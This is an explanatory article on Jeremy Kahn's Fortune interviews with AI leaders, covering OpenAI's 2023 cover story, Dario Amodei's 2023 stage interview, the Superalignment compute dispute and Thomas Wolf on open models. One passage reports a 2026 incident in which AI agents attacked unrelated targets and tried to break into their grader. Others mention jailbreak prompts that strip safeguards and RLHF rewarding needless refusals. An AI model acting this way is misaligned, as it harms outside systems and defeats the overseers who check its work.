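# Jeremy Kahn's Fortune interviews with AI lab leaders and researchers

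## Kahn's work at Fortune and the OpenAI cover story of early 2023

Jeremy Kahn is the artificial intelligence editor of Fortune, an American business magazine. Since 2019 he has interviewed heads and researchers of AI labs, the companies and company divisions, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. The interviews have taken place on conference stages and for long magazine features and a newsletter, and many touch on the risks of AI and its regulation.

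Kahn first worked at Fortune from 1997 to 2004, in its New York office. He then became managing editor of the New Republic, reported from New Delhi between 2007 and 2011, and spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining Fortune in 2019, according to his Fortune staff biography, *Jeremy Kahn*. When Fortune made him AI editor, Talking Biz News reported that he would build a small team, take the newsletter Eye on AI to two issues a week and co-chair the magazine's Brainstorm AI conferences. He is still the lead author of Eye on AI, and he cohosts the vodcast Fortune AI Weekly with the reporter Bea Nolan. Fortune (2025) listed him as a co-chair of that December's Brainstorm AI.

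Readers often credit Kahn with interviews that his colleagues conducted. Alyson Shontell interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (February 2026) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (September 2026), and Sharon Goldman interviewed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (January 2026).

### Stage interviews, profiles and newsletters

When a conference stage interview is recorded or transcribed, readers can see the wording of each question and check whether the guest answered it and whether Kahn came back to it if they didn't. Fortune has put such material online, including a recording of Brainstorm AI 2025. The weakness of stage interviews is that they are short. Fortune's *Agenda* for one day of an earlier Brainstorm AI lists no stage session longer than twenty minutes from two o'clock onwards, and several are ten minutes long. Kahn had fifteen minutes with Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for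 artificial general intelligence, to cover all of the company's work on AI. That leaves time for one or two follow-up questions, and nobody else is on stage to contradict the guest.

The conferences also have commercial partners. On that same agenda, Fortune listed the consultancy Accenture as founding partner, the software company Salesforce as premier partner, and the energy company Iberdrola among the others. Amazon was not listed. Kahn moderated a breakfast session on powering AI that Iberdrola hosted, and one of the four panellists worked for a member of the Iberdrola group. None of this is evidence that a partner influenced Kahn's questions. Fortune's *Brainstorm AI 2026* lists a registration fee of $3,500 for the edition of 7–8 December 2026, which is by invitation only. Much of the audience consists of executives and investors deciding what to do with AI, so questions about products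 probably leave less time for questions about catastrophe.

A profile is a long magazine article for which the journalist talks to many people and selects the quotations, leaving out most of the questions. Readers see one sentence of an answer and can't tell what prompted it or what the speaker said next, so a profile is worse evidence than a stage interview of exactly what someone meant. But it is better evidence of whether a claim is contested, because the writer can compare a lab leader's claim with a rival's, a former employee's or an internal document, which a stage interview almost never allows.

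Newsletter and news interviews are shorter than profiles and usually appear within days of the conversation. Like profiles, they quote selectively, and they have less room for context. Eye on AI also carries Kahn's commentary and his digests of conference sessions, such as *Highlights from Fortune Brainstorm AI San Francisco* (Kahn, 2025), so a quotation there may be a second-hand report of what someone said on stage. In those cases, the recording of the session is the better source.

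### The terms that recur

Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a single system that could learn to do almost any task at least as well as a human. There is no agreed test for whether a system counts as AGI, and some of the people Kahn has interviewed think the idea is confused.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of programming each behaviour, so a model can do well in training and still act in ways nobody wanted.

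Existential risk, in this context, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It does not include disasters that a society could recover from. People at the labs most often discuss a failure of alignment in a very capable system as the way this could happen.

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI's help, such as making a biological weapon or writing malicious software. A perfectly obedient model would still pose this risk because it would also obey criminals. Labs try to limit misuse by restricting access and by training models to refuse certain requests.

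Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Typically, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. The method rewards what raters approve of, which is close to what users want but can differ from it, for instance when a wrong answer sounds convincing.

### Kahn's interviews before ChatGPT

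Kahn was writing about AGI well before most business readers had heard of it, though his early features contain little on its dangers. In *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*, Kahn (2020) treated the pursuit of AGI mainly as a corporate race. He recounted Elon Musk's public warnings. OpenAI and Microsoft both refused to let their executives give interviews about their partnership.

The passage on risk concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI withheld the most powerful version, telling journalists that people might use it to produce fake news and disinformation. Several computer scientists accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after seeing little evidence that people had abused the weaker versions. Zachary Lipton, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, accused OpenAI of "aggressive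 press manipulation" to raise money. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this by email and asked people to judge the company by the impact of its work.

A photograph in an archived issue of the Fortune newsletter shows Kahn interviewing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky on stage at the Web Summit conference in late 2022. The issue's headline warned readers not to assume that generative AI would lead to AGI. Neither guest worked at a lab. Fortune listed people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta as speakers at its 2022 Brainstorm AI conference, which Kahn co-chaired, but his role as co-chair does not prove that he interviewed all of them.

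### The cover story on OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. Eight weeks after the release, Fortune published *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), its cover story on the company for the February/March 2023 issue. Kahn wrote it, and Michal Lev-Ram and Jessica Mathews contributed reporting. They drew on confidential financial documents and conversations with current and former OpenAI staff.

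The documents explain much of the former staff's worries. A group including Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly out of fear that Google, which had just bought DeepMind, would end up controlling AGI. By 2022 OpenAI was projecting revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options. It forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. Microsoft was about to bring its total investment to $13 billion, in a deal that Kahn described as OpenAI "lending the company to Microsoft". Once the first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then 49% until it had earned $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also have a 49% share, up to about $150 billion. Microsoft's share and theirs would revert to the nonprofit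 only after they reached those caps.

Current and former insiders told Fortune that OpenAI's priorities had begun to shift after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Its broad research agenda narrowed to language. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had defended this as focusing on the most promising path to AGI. Some former employees gave another reason: pressure to work on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT) grew after Microsoft's first investment, partly because these models could make money straight away. One said the company had come to focus on creating products at the expense of the most interesting questions.

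The accusations about safety were harsher. OpenAI no longer published all its research and code, citing the danger of misuse. Former employees said the company also had commercial reasons, because selling access to a model while keeping the model itself private protects intellectual property and revenue. One of them said that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, paid "lip service" to safety, that this often looked like "a fig leaf for business concerns", and that the company brushed real safety concerns aside. This person gave the example of DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI had limited access to it for fear of misuse, then quickly dropped the limits once Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. Some former employees said that shifts of this kind helped drive a dozen colleagues, many of them safety researchers, to leave in 2021 and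 found Anthropic.

Kahn explained that the speakers are anonymous because of non-disclosure agreements and a wish not to alienate powerful people connected with OpenAI. Readers therefore can't judge how senior they were or whether they left on bad terms. The only specific case is DALL-E 2, and OpenAI replied that it widened access only after careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems. Both accounts fit the order of events. OpenAI could have finished its tests and noticed its rivals in the same month, and the article doesn't contain the internal records needed to determine which prompted the decision.

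In 2020 outsiders complained that OpenAI had overstated the danger of GPT-2, and in 2023 former insiders complained that it neglected dangers. The two groups would have disagreed about how risky the models were, but both suspected that the company talked about safety when it was good for business.

Of the three OpenAI leaders who answered in the article, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, made the most substantial argument. "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab," she said, because only releasing a technology shows how people will use and misuse it. She said, for example, that OpenAI had not foreseen that writing software would become one of the most popular uses of GPT-3. The company's greatest fear for that model had been political disinformation, but the most common malicious use turned out to be advertising spam. She added that early releases soften the shock that powerful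 AI will bring to society.

The history of ChatGPT supports Murati's point about prediction. A team began building it in early 2022 to improve language models by reinforcement learning, since a conversation supplies constant feedback. Brockman recalled that test users didn't know what to talk to it about. The company tried to build specialist chatbots instead but lacked the data, and released the general one almost as a last resort. Brockman admitted that he had doubted it would work.

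But critics crudely compare releasing products this way to handing out loaded guns to learn whether people will shoot one another. Learning from a release works for harms that arrive gradually and that a company can correct, such as spam. It helps much less with a harm that is severe the first time it happens, and the record with GPT-3 includes no such case to learn from.

Sutskever denied that OpenAI had come to care less about safety. He said that safety work had been "localized to one team" before the split that produced Anthropic, that it was now every team's responsibility, and that "the amount of safety work we are doing keeps increasing." This may well have been true, but it doesn't fully answer the former employee's complaint, which was about what happened when a safety concern conflicted with a product decision. A lab can do more safety work every year and still overrule it in those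 conflicts. A company that had just lost many of its safety specialists could also say that safety was every team's job. Because the article is a profile, readers can't tell whether Fortune pressed Sutskever on either point.

Brockman defended the partnership by arguing that Microsoft already had the thousands of salespeople OpenAI would otherwise have needed to hire, so OpenAI could earn revenue while staying less commercial than it would have been alone. Sutskever acknowledged that the deal had created an expectation of useful products.

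The article's discussion of safety is almost entirely about misuse and unreliability. Marcus warned of a flood of cheap misinformation, and pointed to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were plausible but wrong. Maya Horowitz of the security firm Check Point said her team had got ChatGPT to compose every phase of a cyberattack, from the phishing email to the malicious code. Murati shared that worry and said OpenAI was researching ways to "align" its models so they wouldn't write malware, though there was no easy fix. The article hardly mentions government rules for dangerous AI. The legal threats Kahn described were copyright and licensing lawsuits, and a possible European right for creators to keep their work out of training data. He quoted none of the three OpenAI leaders on extinction or loss of control.

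### Where Altman's quotations came from

The story became famous for a remark about existential risk that Altman made to Connie Loizos, the founder of the media company StrictlyVC, rather than to Fortune. Loizos interviewed him at a venture-capital event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023. Asked about the best case for AI, he said it was "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it", then added that "the worst case is lights-out for all of us." Kahn described the scene and named Loizos in the article.

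The other direct quotations from Altman have similar origins. His comments that the technology was "impressive but not robust" and that the excitement had surprised him came from the same evening. His statement that humanity probably needs AGI to survive and his estimate of what each ChatGPT conversation cost were both tweets. His line about needing far more money than he had expected came from a 2019 interview with Wired, and Kahn had already used it in his 2020 feature. The article contains no quotation that Altman clearly gave to Kahn, Lev-Ram or Mathews, and no statement that he had declined to talk. Fortune probably did not interview him for the story, although a background conversation is possible.

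Fortune's other coverage that week and the next suggests the same conclusion. Shontell (2023), in *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We're not ready*, her editor's letter for the issue, presented the "lights-out" line as something Altman had "recently said". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*, traced the line to the January event. A week later, Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT "breaks capitalism"*, had to quote an interview Altman had given to Forbes. The same article credits Kahn with speaking to several former OpenAI employees, but there is no record of which of the three journalists spoke to Murati, Brockman and Sutskever.

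Altman has since sounded much more optimistic in public. On a podcast in July 2026, he agreed that the singularity, the hypothesised point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, had begun, and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him on this, again from a conversation with someone other than Kahn.

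## The stage interview with Dario Amodei, July 2023

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with other researchers to found Anthropic, and he became its chief executive. Kahn interviewed him on 10 July 2023, five months after the cover story on OpenAI, at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Deer Valley, Utah. Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2023* (2023) lists the session as "How Anthropic is paving the way for responsible A.I." Much of the first half was about the company's chatbot, Claude, and the discussion of regulation and risk came later. Fortune published the full transcript on 26 September as *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). By then the company had raised billions from Amazon, Google and others.

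### Two reasons for leaving OpenAI

Kahn began by asking why Amodei had left OpenAI. Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group there held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models keep improving as developers train them with more computing power, with "almost no end to this". The second was that scaling alone is not enough, because more computing power doesn't determine what a model's values should be. He said the group trusted one another, so they started a company.

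He explained his reasoning for the second belief a month later on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A language model learns by predicting what comes next, and getting better at that means learning more facts about the world. This training task doesn't determine what values the model should have or what it should do with those facts, so a developer has to supply the values separately, however capable the model becomes.

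In its introduction to the transcript, Fortune promised Amodei's "concerns with OpenAI", but his answer contains no complaint about how OpenAI behaved. Kahn had reported in his cover story that some former employees blamed the departures partly on commercial pressure, but he didn't ask Amodei about this and moved on to Claude. Amodei seems to have been blunter since. According to a summary of his June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving, which he hadn't mentioned to Kahn in 2023.

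### How constitutional AI works

Asked what made Claude different, Amodei named constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. He described a loop in which Anthropic gives the model a set of principles and asks it to answer a question or do some other task. A second copy of the model checks whether the answer violates any of the principles. Anthropic then trains the model on that feedback, so that later answers fit the principles better. Because the model evaluates its own answers, people don't have to rate them.

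Most chatbots at the time relied on RLHF, in which people rate the model's answers. Amodei objected that the result is opaque. If someone asks why the model gave a particular answer, the developer can only reply that it reflects the average preference of a thousand or so raters. With a constitution, the developer can point to a sentence in the document. This makes the developer more open about its aims, but it doesn't show that the model learned the principle. The second copy of the model also shares the first one's blind spots, so it may miss the first one's mistakes.

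Kahn asked how constitutional AI differed from a hidden prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation without showing them to the user. Amodei compared a prompt to giving someone an instruction and constitutional AI to sending them to school. Training changes the model's parameters, but a prompt does not.

Kahn then raised a weakness of RLHF. A rater who is checking for harm will approve of a refusal because it contains nothing harmful, so the model may learn that declining to answer is a safe way to score well. Amodei agreed, and said constitutional AI "tends to have an edge" when a model has to be informative on a tricky subject without giving offence. Kahn's point is a good one, but he was in effect making Anthropic's case for it. He didn't ask who chose the principles or what happens when two of them conflict.

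The evidence on stage was two examples picked for a demonstration, which can't show which method works better in general. Kahn played a clip in which two models answered the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The RLHF model gave a confused answer, while the constitutional model identified the question as a joke, although Amodei admitted that its answer had gone past too fast to read. When asked why they hated people, the RLHF model gave another confused answer, and the constitutional model explained why people get angry with each other and how to feel less angry.

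In January 2026 Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution, replacing the list of separate principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. It now uses the constitution to produce training material as well as to judge answers.

### Advice to governments

Amodei had recently met President Joe Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Kahn asked what he was telling them about regulation and what worried them about companies like his.

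Amodei thought robust regulation would take about two years to put in place, and computing power was growing so fast that progress surprised even people who expected it. He therefore said governments should work out where AI would be by then and write rules for that: "Don't regulate what's happening now." He also said they should invest in measuring harm, because a model can give acceptable replies to a million test questions and a dangerous reply to the next. Without better ways to find such failures, it is hard to say what any rule should require.

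On the other half of the question, Amodei said only that his advice "generally made sense to them". Kahn then turned to the next questioner, so the audience didn't hear what Biden, Harris or Sunak feared.

Amodei's estimate of two years was about right. The earliest state law he credits Anthropic with helping to pass, California's SB 53, dates from 2025. But it is a transparency law, much weaker than rules designed around the models of 2025. Amodei explained why Anthropic had settled for a transparency law in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so laws written ahead of time were likely to create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers. He said Anthropic had repeatedly seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy.

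This is hard to reconcile with his first message to Kahn. A government that had followed that message in 2023 would have written the kind of anticipatory law he later considered likely to fail. His second message holds up much better, since in the 2026 essay he attributes the difficulty largely to not knowing what to measure. Whatever his motives, both positions spared AI companies binding rules in the meantime.

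By June 2026 Amodei wanted much more. He proposed that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. He thought the steps governments had begun to take were at least a year late. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he went further and asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

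### Kahn separates misuse from loss of control

Ken Washington, chief technology officer of the medical device company Medtronic, then asked from the audience whether AI needs special precautions once it controls a robot. Amodei agreed that a robot can injure or kill someone by moving the wrong way. But he didn't think this was so different from the problem with a chatbot that knows a lot about biology, which could do great harm just by telling a bad actor something dangerous.

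Kahn's follow-up was his best question of the session. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that spring to warn about superintelligence, and Sam Altman had also spoken of existential risk. Kahn said a recipe for a deadly virus was "not the sort of risks" he thought they had in mind, and asked Amodei about the risks they did mean. Without that question, the audience might have left thinking that AI safety means stopping chatbots from answering certain questions.

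Amodei replied that the existential risks were real but "not happening today", and sorted his worries by when he expected them:

- In the short term, bias and misinformation, which already existed.
- In a couple of years, as models improved at science, engineering and biology, people would be able to do "very bad things" that they couldn't have done without them.
- In the long term, models would act as well as produce text, through robots or on the internet. They could become too autonomous and hard to stop, and at the extreme this could threaten humanity's existence.

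He told the audience not to "freak out" about the last of these, but Fortune's report that evening, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023), used it as the headline.

### The forecast about biology

"A couple of years" from July 2023 means roughly the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from that summer, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

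Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for the project had expected 27% and 12%. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result is less reassuring than those figures suggest. Participants with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% without it), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds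 on the core tasks.

There is no good evidence that Amodei's forecast had come true for complete beginners in 2025. The trial provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence when a model suggests one.

Anthropic was more cautious about its own products. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone seeking a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Participants in the trial had access to that model. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic had not shown that the model would give such help.

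Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known kinds of weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached it in July 2026. According to the company's Transparency Hub, it did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and released it with the same protections. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model could replace the very specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. According to MCNAIR's review of the public evidence, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR noted that this assessment depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

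These are a company's judgements about its own models, and a decision to apply safeguards doesn't show that anyone could have made a weapon if the safeguards were absent. Still, Anthropic has commercial reasons to prefer to find safeguards unnecessary, because they cost money and annoy legitimate biologists. Amodei's estimate of when biological risks would arrive has also moved later. In June 2026 he wrote that they "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that Claude Mythos Preview had made plain. His general forecast of dangerous misuse looks right, but the hacking risks came before the biological ones and somewhat later than he told Kahn.

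### The forecast about control

Amodei gave no date for models becoming hard to control, which makes this forecast difficult to get wrong. But he described quite specifically how it would happen, and his description fits a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

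He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and he called for labs to slow down. On stage in 2023, he had told the audience not to freak out. He explains the difference by saying that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. That seems a reasonable defence of what he said on stage, but it won't reassure people who think rules take years to write.

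Other evidence points to a less advanced stage. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That report predates the Hugging Face incident, but the incident doesn't contradict it, since an attack that does little damage is much less serious than a permanent loss of control.

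### Open models and energy

Kahn next asked about open models, whose developers feared that regulation would "kill off" their work. Amodei said that open models are very good for science but harder to control than closed ones. Once people can download a model, its maker can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. He strongly supported open models while they were small, certainly up to about the level of the best systems of 2023. He was "a little concerned" that in two or three years the stakes would be too high to keep them safe. He didn't want to ban them, but thought "we should be looking very carefully at their implications."

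Kahn didn't ask who "we" were, or mention that Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on free competitors. A sceptical listener would have wanted Amodei to address this conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The two or three years have now passed. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the strongest closed ones by months, so they exceeded the level Amodei was comfortable with long ago. If a closed model needs special protections against helping with known biological weapons, an open model of similar ability will probably exist soon, and its users can remove those protections. The damage this has done so far is harder to judge.

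Amodei's 2026 proposals, like his answer to Kahn, depend on the amount of computing power used in training. His list doesn't mention open models, but one item would require developers of advanced models to protect their trained parameters from theft, which makes little sense for a company that gives them away. Another would let the government reverse a model's release, which could work for a service running on a company's own computers but not for files that thousands of people have already copied.

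Kahn also asked about the climate. Amodei said that Anthropic's cloud providers bought carbon offsets, and that training would use a lot of energy once models cost billions of dollars. He said models might also save energy by doing work that would otherwise have used it. He didn't know which effect would be larger, and Kahn didn't pursue the question.

### "Maybe 10% or 20%"

For his last question, Kahn asked whether Amodei was on the whole an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei said he was a bit of both. He guessed that things would go really well, but said there was a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that "this will go wrong". He said preventing that was the job of Anthropic and others.

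Nobody asked what "wrong" meant. Kahn's question was about the overall impact of the technology, so the figure could also cover a terrible pandemic that humanity survives, although it is natural to read it as an estimate of existential risk, which Amodei had mentioned a few minutes earlier. Amodei gave no time period either. His answer is consistent with a 15% chance of extinction by 2033 and with a 15% chance of some serious disaster this century, which are very different beliefs.

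Amodei gave later interviewers a higher number but no better definition of the outcome. At a conference in September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). This is his most recent clearly sourced figure. He may have grown more worried since 2023, but because he defined neither outcome, the higher figure may equally reflect no change in his view. Axios also noted that he had used 25% before.

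Journalists have tended to blur the difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Amodei's 25% beside Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction, as if they were estimates of the same event. Scribner gave Amodei's range as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", and quoted Hinton as saying that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

An interviewer can ask a precise question, even if the answer is still a guess. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). His estimate specifies an outcome and a deadline, and Kahn could have got both from Amodei with one more question if there had been time.

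By November 2026 Amodei was resisting putting a probability on disaster at all. He wrote that it was wrong to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the risks depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. With the right choices, he thought, "we can make them very small." This is consistent with his earlier numbers, since he could believe that good choices would make the danger very small and still doubt that people will make them. But it leaves out how likely he thinks those choices are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

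## Conference sessions and interviews with researchers, late 2023 to 2025

Few conference sessions on risk or regulation from these years are clearly Kahn's. In London in April 2024, Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, said that asking big technology companies to police AI was like turning to oil companies to solve climate change. He thought elected governments should regulate AI. Goldman (2024), in *AI leaders tackle tough questions at Fortune Brainstorm AI London*, described Leahy's panel without naming a moderator. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, spoke in San Francisco in December 2025, but Fortune's *Brainstorm AI* page lists no interviewer for his session. The interviews Kahn certainly conducted include two on stage, a set of anonymous ones about OpenAI, and one with a researcher at Anthropic.

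### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control an AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company said such a system could pose an existential risk and that nobody yet knew how to stop it "going rogue". It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means the use of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher.

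The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He ended by asking his colleagues to act with the gravitas their work called for and said he was counting on them to change the company's culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that day.

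Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power ...* that the team had never received what OpenAI promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said it got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra GPU time for new projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people controlling a superintelligence. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

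How badly OpenAI broke the promise depends on what the promise meant, which one source told Kahn nobody had explained to the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year. All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But at 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months, so the sources' statement doesn't show that OpenAI was behind schedule under that reading.

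According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received 1–2% of compute. That is well under 4% if both percentages refer to the July 2023 stock of compute. The gap would be smaller if the New Yorker's figure is a share of OpenAI's later, larger total.

The refused requests and the end of the team are better evidence than the percentages. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have needed a team to use it. OpenAI may have spent the rest on other safety research. It could have answered much of the story by giving one number, but it did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and neither did McGrew or Murati.

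The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive after the staff rebelled. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, and several said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems went back to the team's first days. If that source is right, Altman's firing and return can't fully explain the shortage, and it is harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders ever meant to keep the promise.

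Kahn's sources were anonymous, as in the 2023 cover story, but this time readers know much more about why. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that allowed it to take back that equity if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and had never enforced it. Kahn's evidence is also better than in 2023, because Leike had complained about compute under his own name and the sources identified an executive who had turned the team down.

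Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike publicly, though not to Kahn, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing the models the company was developing than on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team on nearly the opposite view, that people would need new methods before a superintelligence existed because they might be unable to control one afterwards. The two sides disagreed about whether tests on today's models, which are good at finding those models' problems, also give enough warning of the problems of a far more capable system. Neither side offered evidence that could settle the question.

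### Thomas Wolf on the security of open models

On 7 October 2024, Kahn interviewed Thomas Wolf on stage at the CogX Global Leadership Summit in London. Wolf is a cofounder and the chief scientific officer of Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models. Kahn (2024) summarized the conversation in his newsletter the next day, under the title *Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf says open-source AI’s benefits far outweigh its risks*. Because the summary is Kahn's own, it gives his objections in more detail than Wolf's replies.

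When Kahn pressed him on security, Wolf cited Linux, the free operating system. Anyone can read its code, so many people look for flaws and fix them. He said such open software had turned out more secure than proprietary software, and he expected the same of AI.

Kahn told him he was less confident, for two reasons. Someone who has a model's weights (the trained parameters) can easily construct prompts, some of which look like gibberish to a person, that make it ignore its safeguards. The model might then leak private data, write malware or give out a recipe for a biological weapon. Researchers had also shown that prompts designed using an open model's weights work reasonably well against closed models, so an open model could make other companies' products less safe too.

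Wolf conceded that open models might be more vulnerable until researchers learned to protect them, but insisted that in the long run, having many people examine them would make the technology more secure.

The comparison with Linux is weaker than Wolf allowed. A programmer can find a fault in an operating system by reading its source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Repairs are a bigger problem, because people who run Linux install fixes to keep attackers out, while someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to install one. Amodei had already reminded Kahn's audience in 2023 that nobody can recall a downloaded model. More scrutiny could still protect businesses that use open models honestly, but it does little to prevent misuse by the person who downloaded the model.

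Kahn also raised the complaint that Meta called its models open source while restricting their licences and not fully disclosing the training data. Wolf preferred to think of openness as a spectrum, on which Meta's models were "semi-open". That description is sensible, but the Linux argument depends on outsiders being able to examine everything, and they can't examine training data that Meta hasn't disclosed.

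Wolf's better argument was that AI had mostly strengthened a few giant companies. Even OpenAI and Anthropic relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power. He said the only way to prevent a monopoly was to make the technology freely available. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this, since it sells consulting and tools to businesses that build with AI. Wolf told Kahn the company was taking in more cash than it spent.

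The French lab Mistral made much the same argument in July 2026, when it objected that a report on AI companies' safety penalised open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's statement that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. Mistral added that businesses can build the safety controls they need into an open model.

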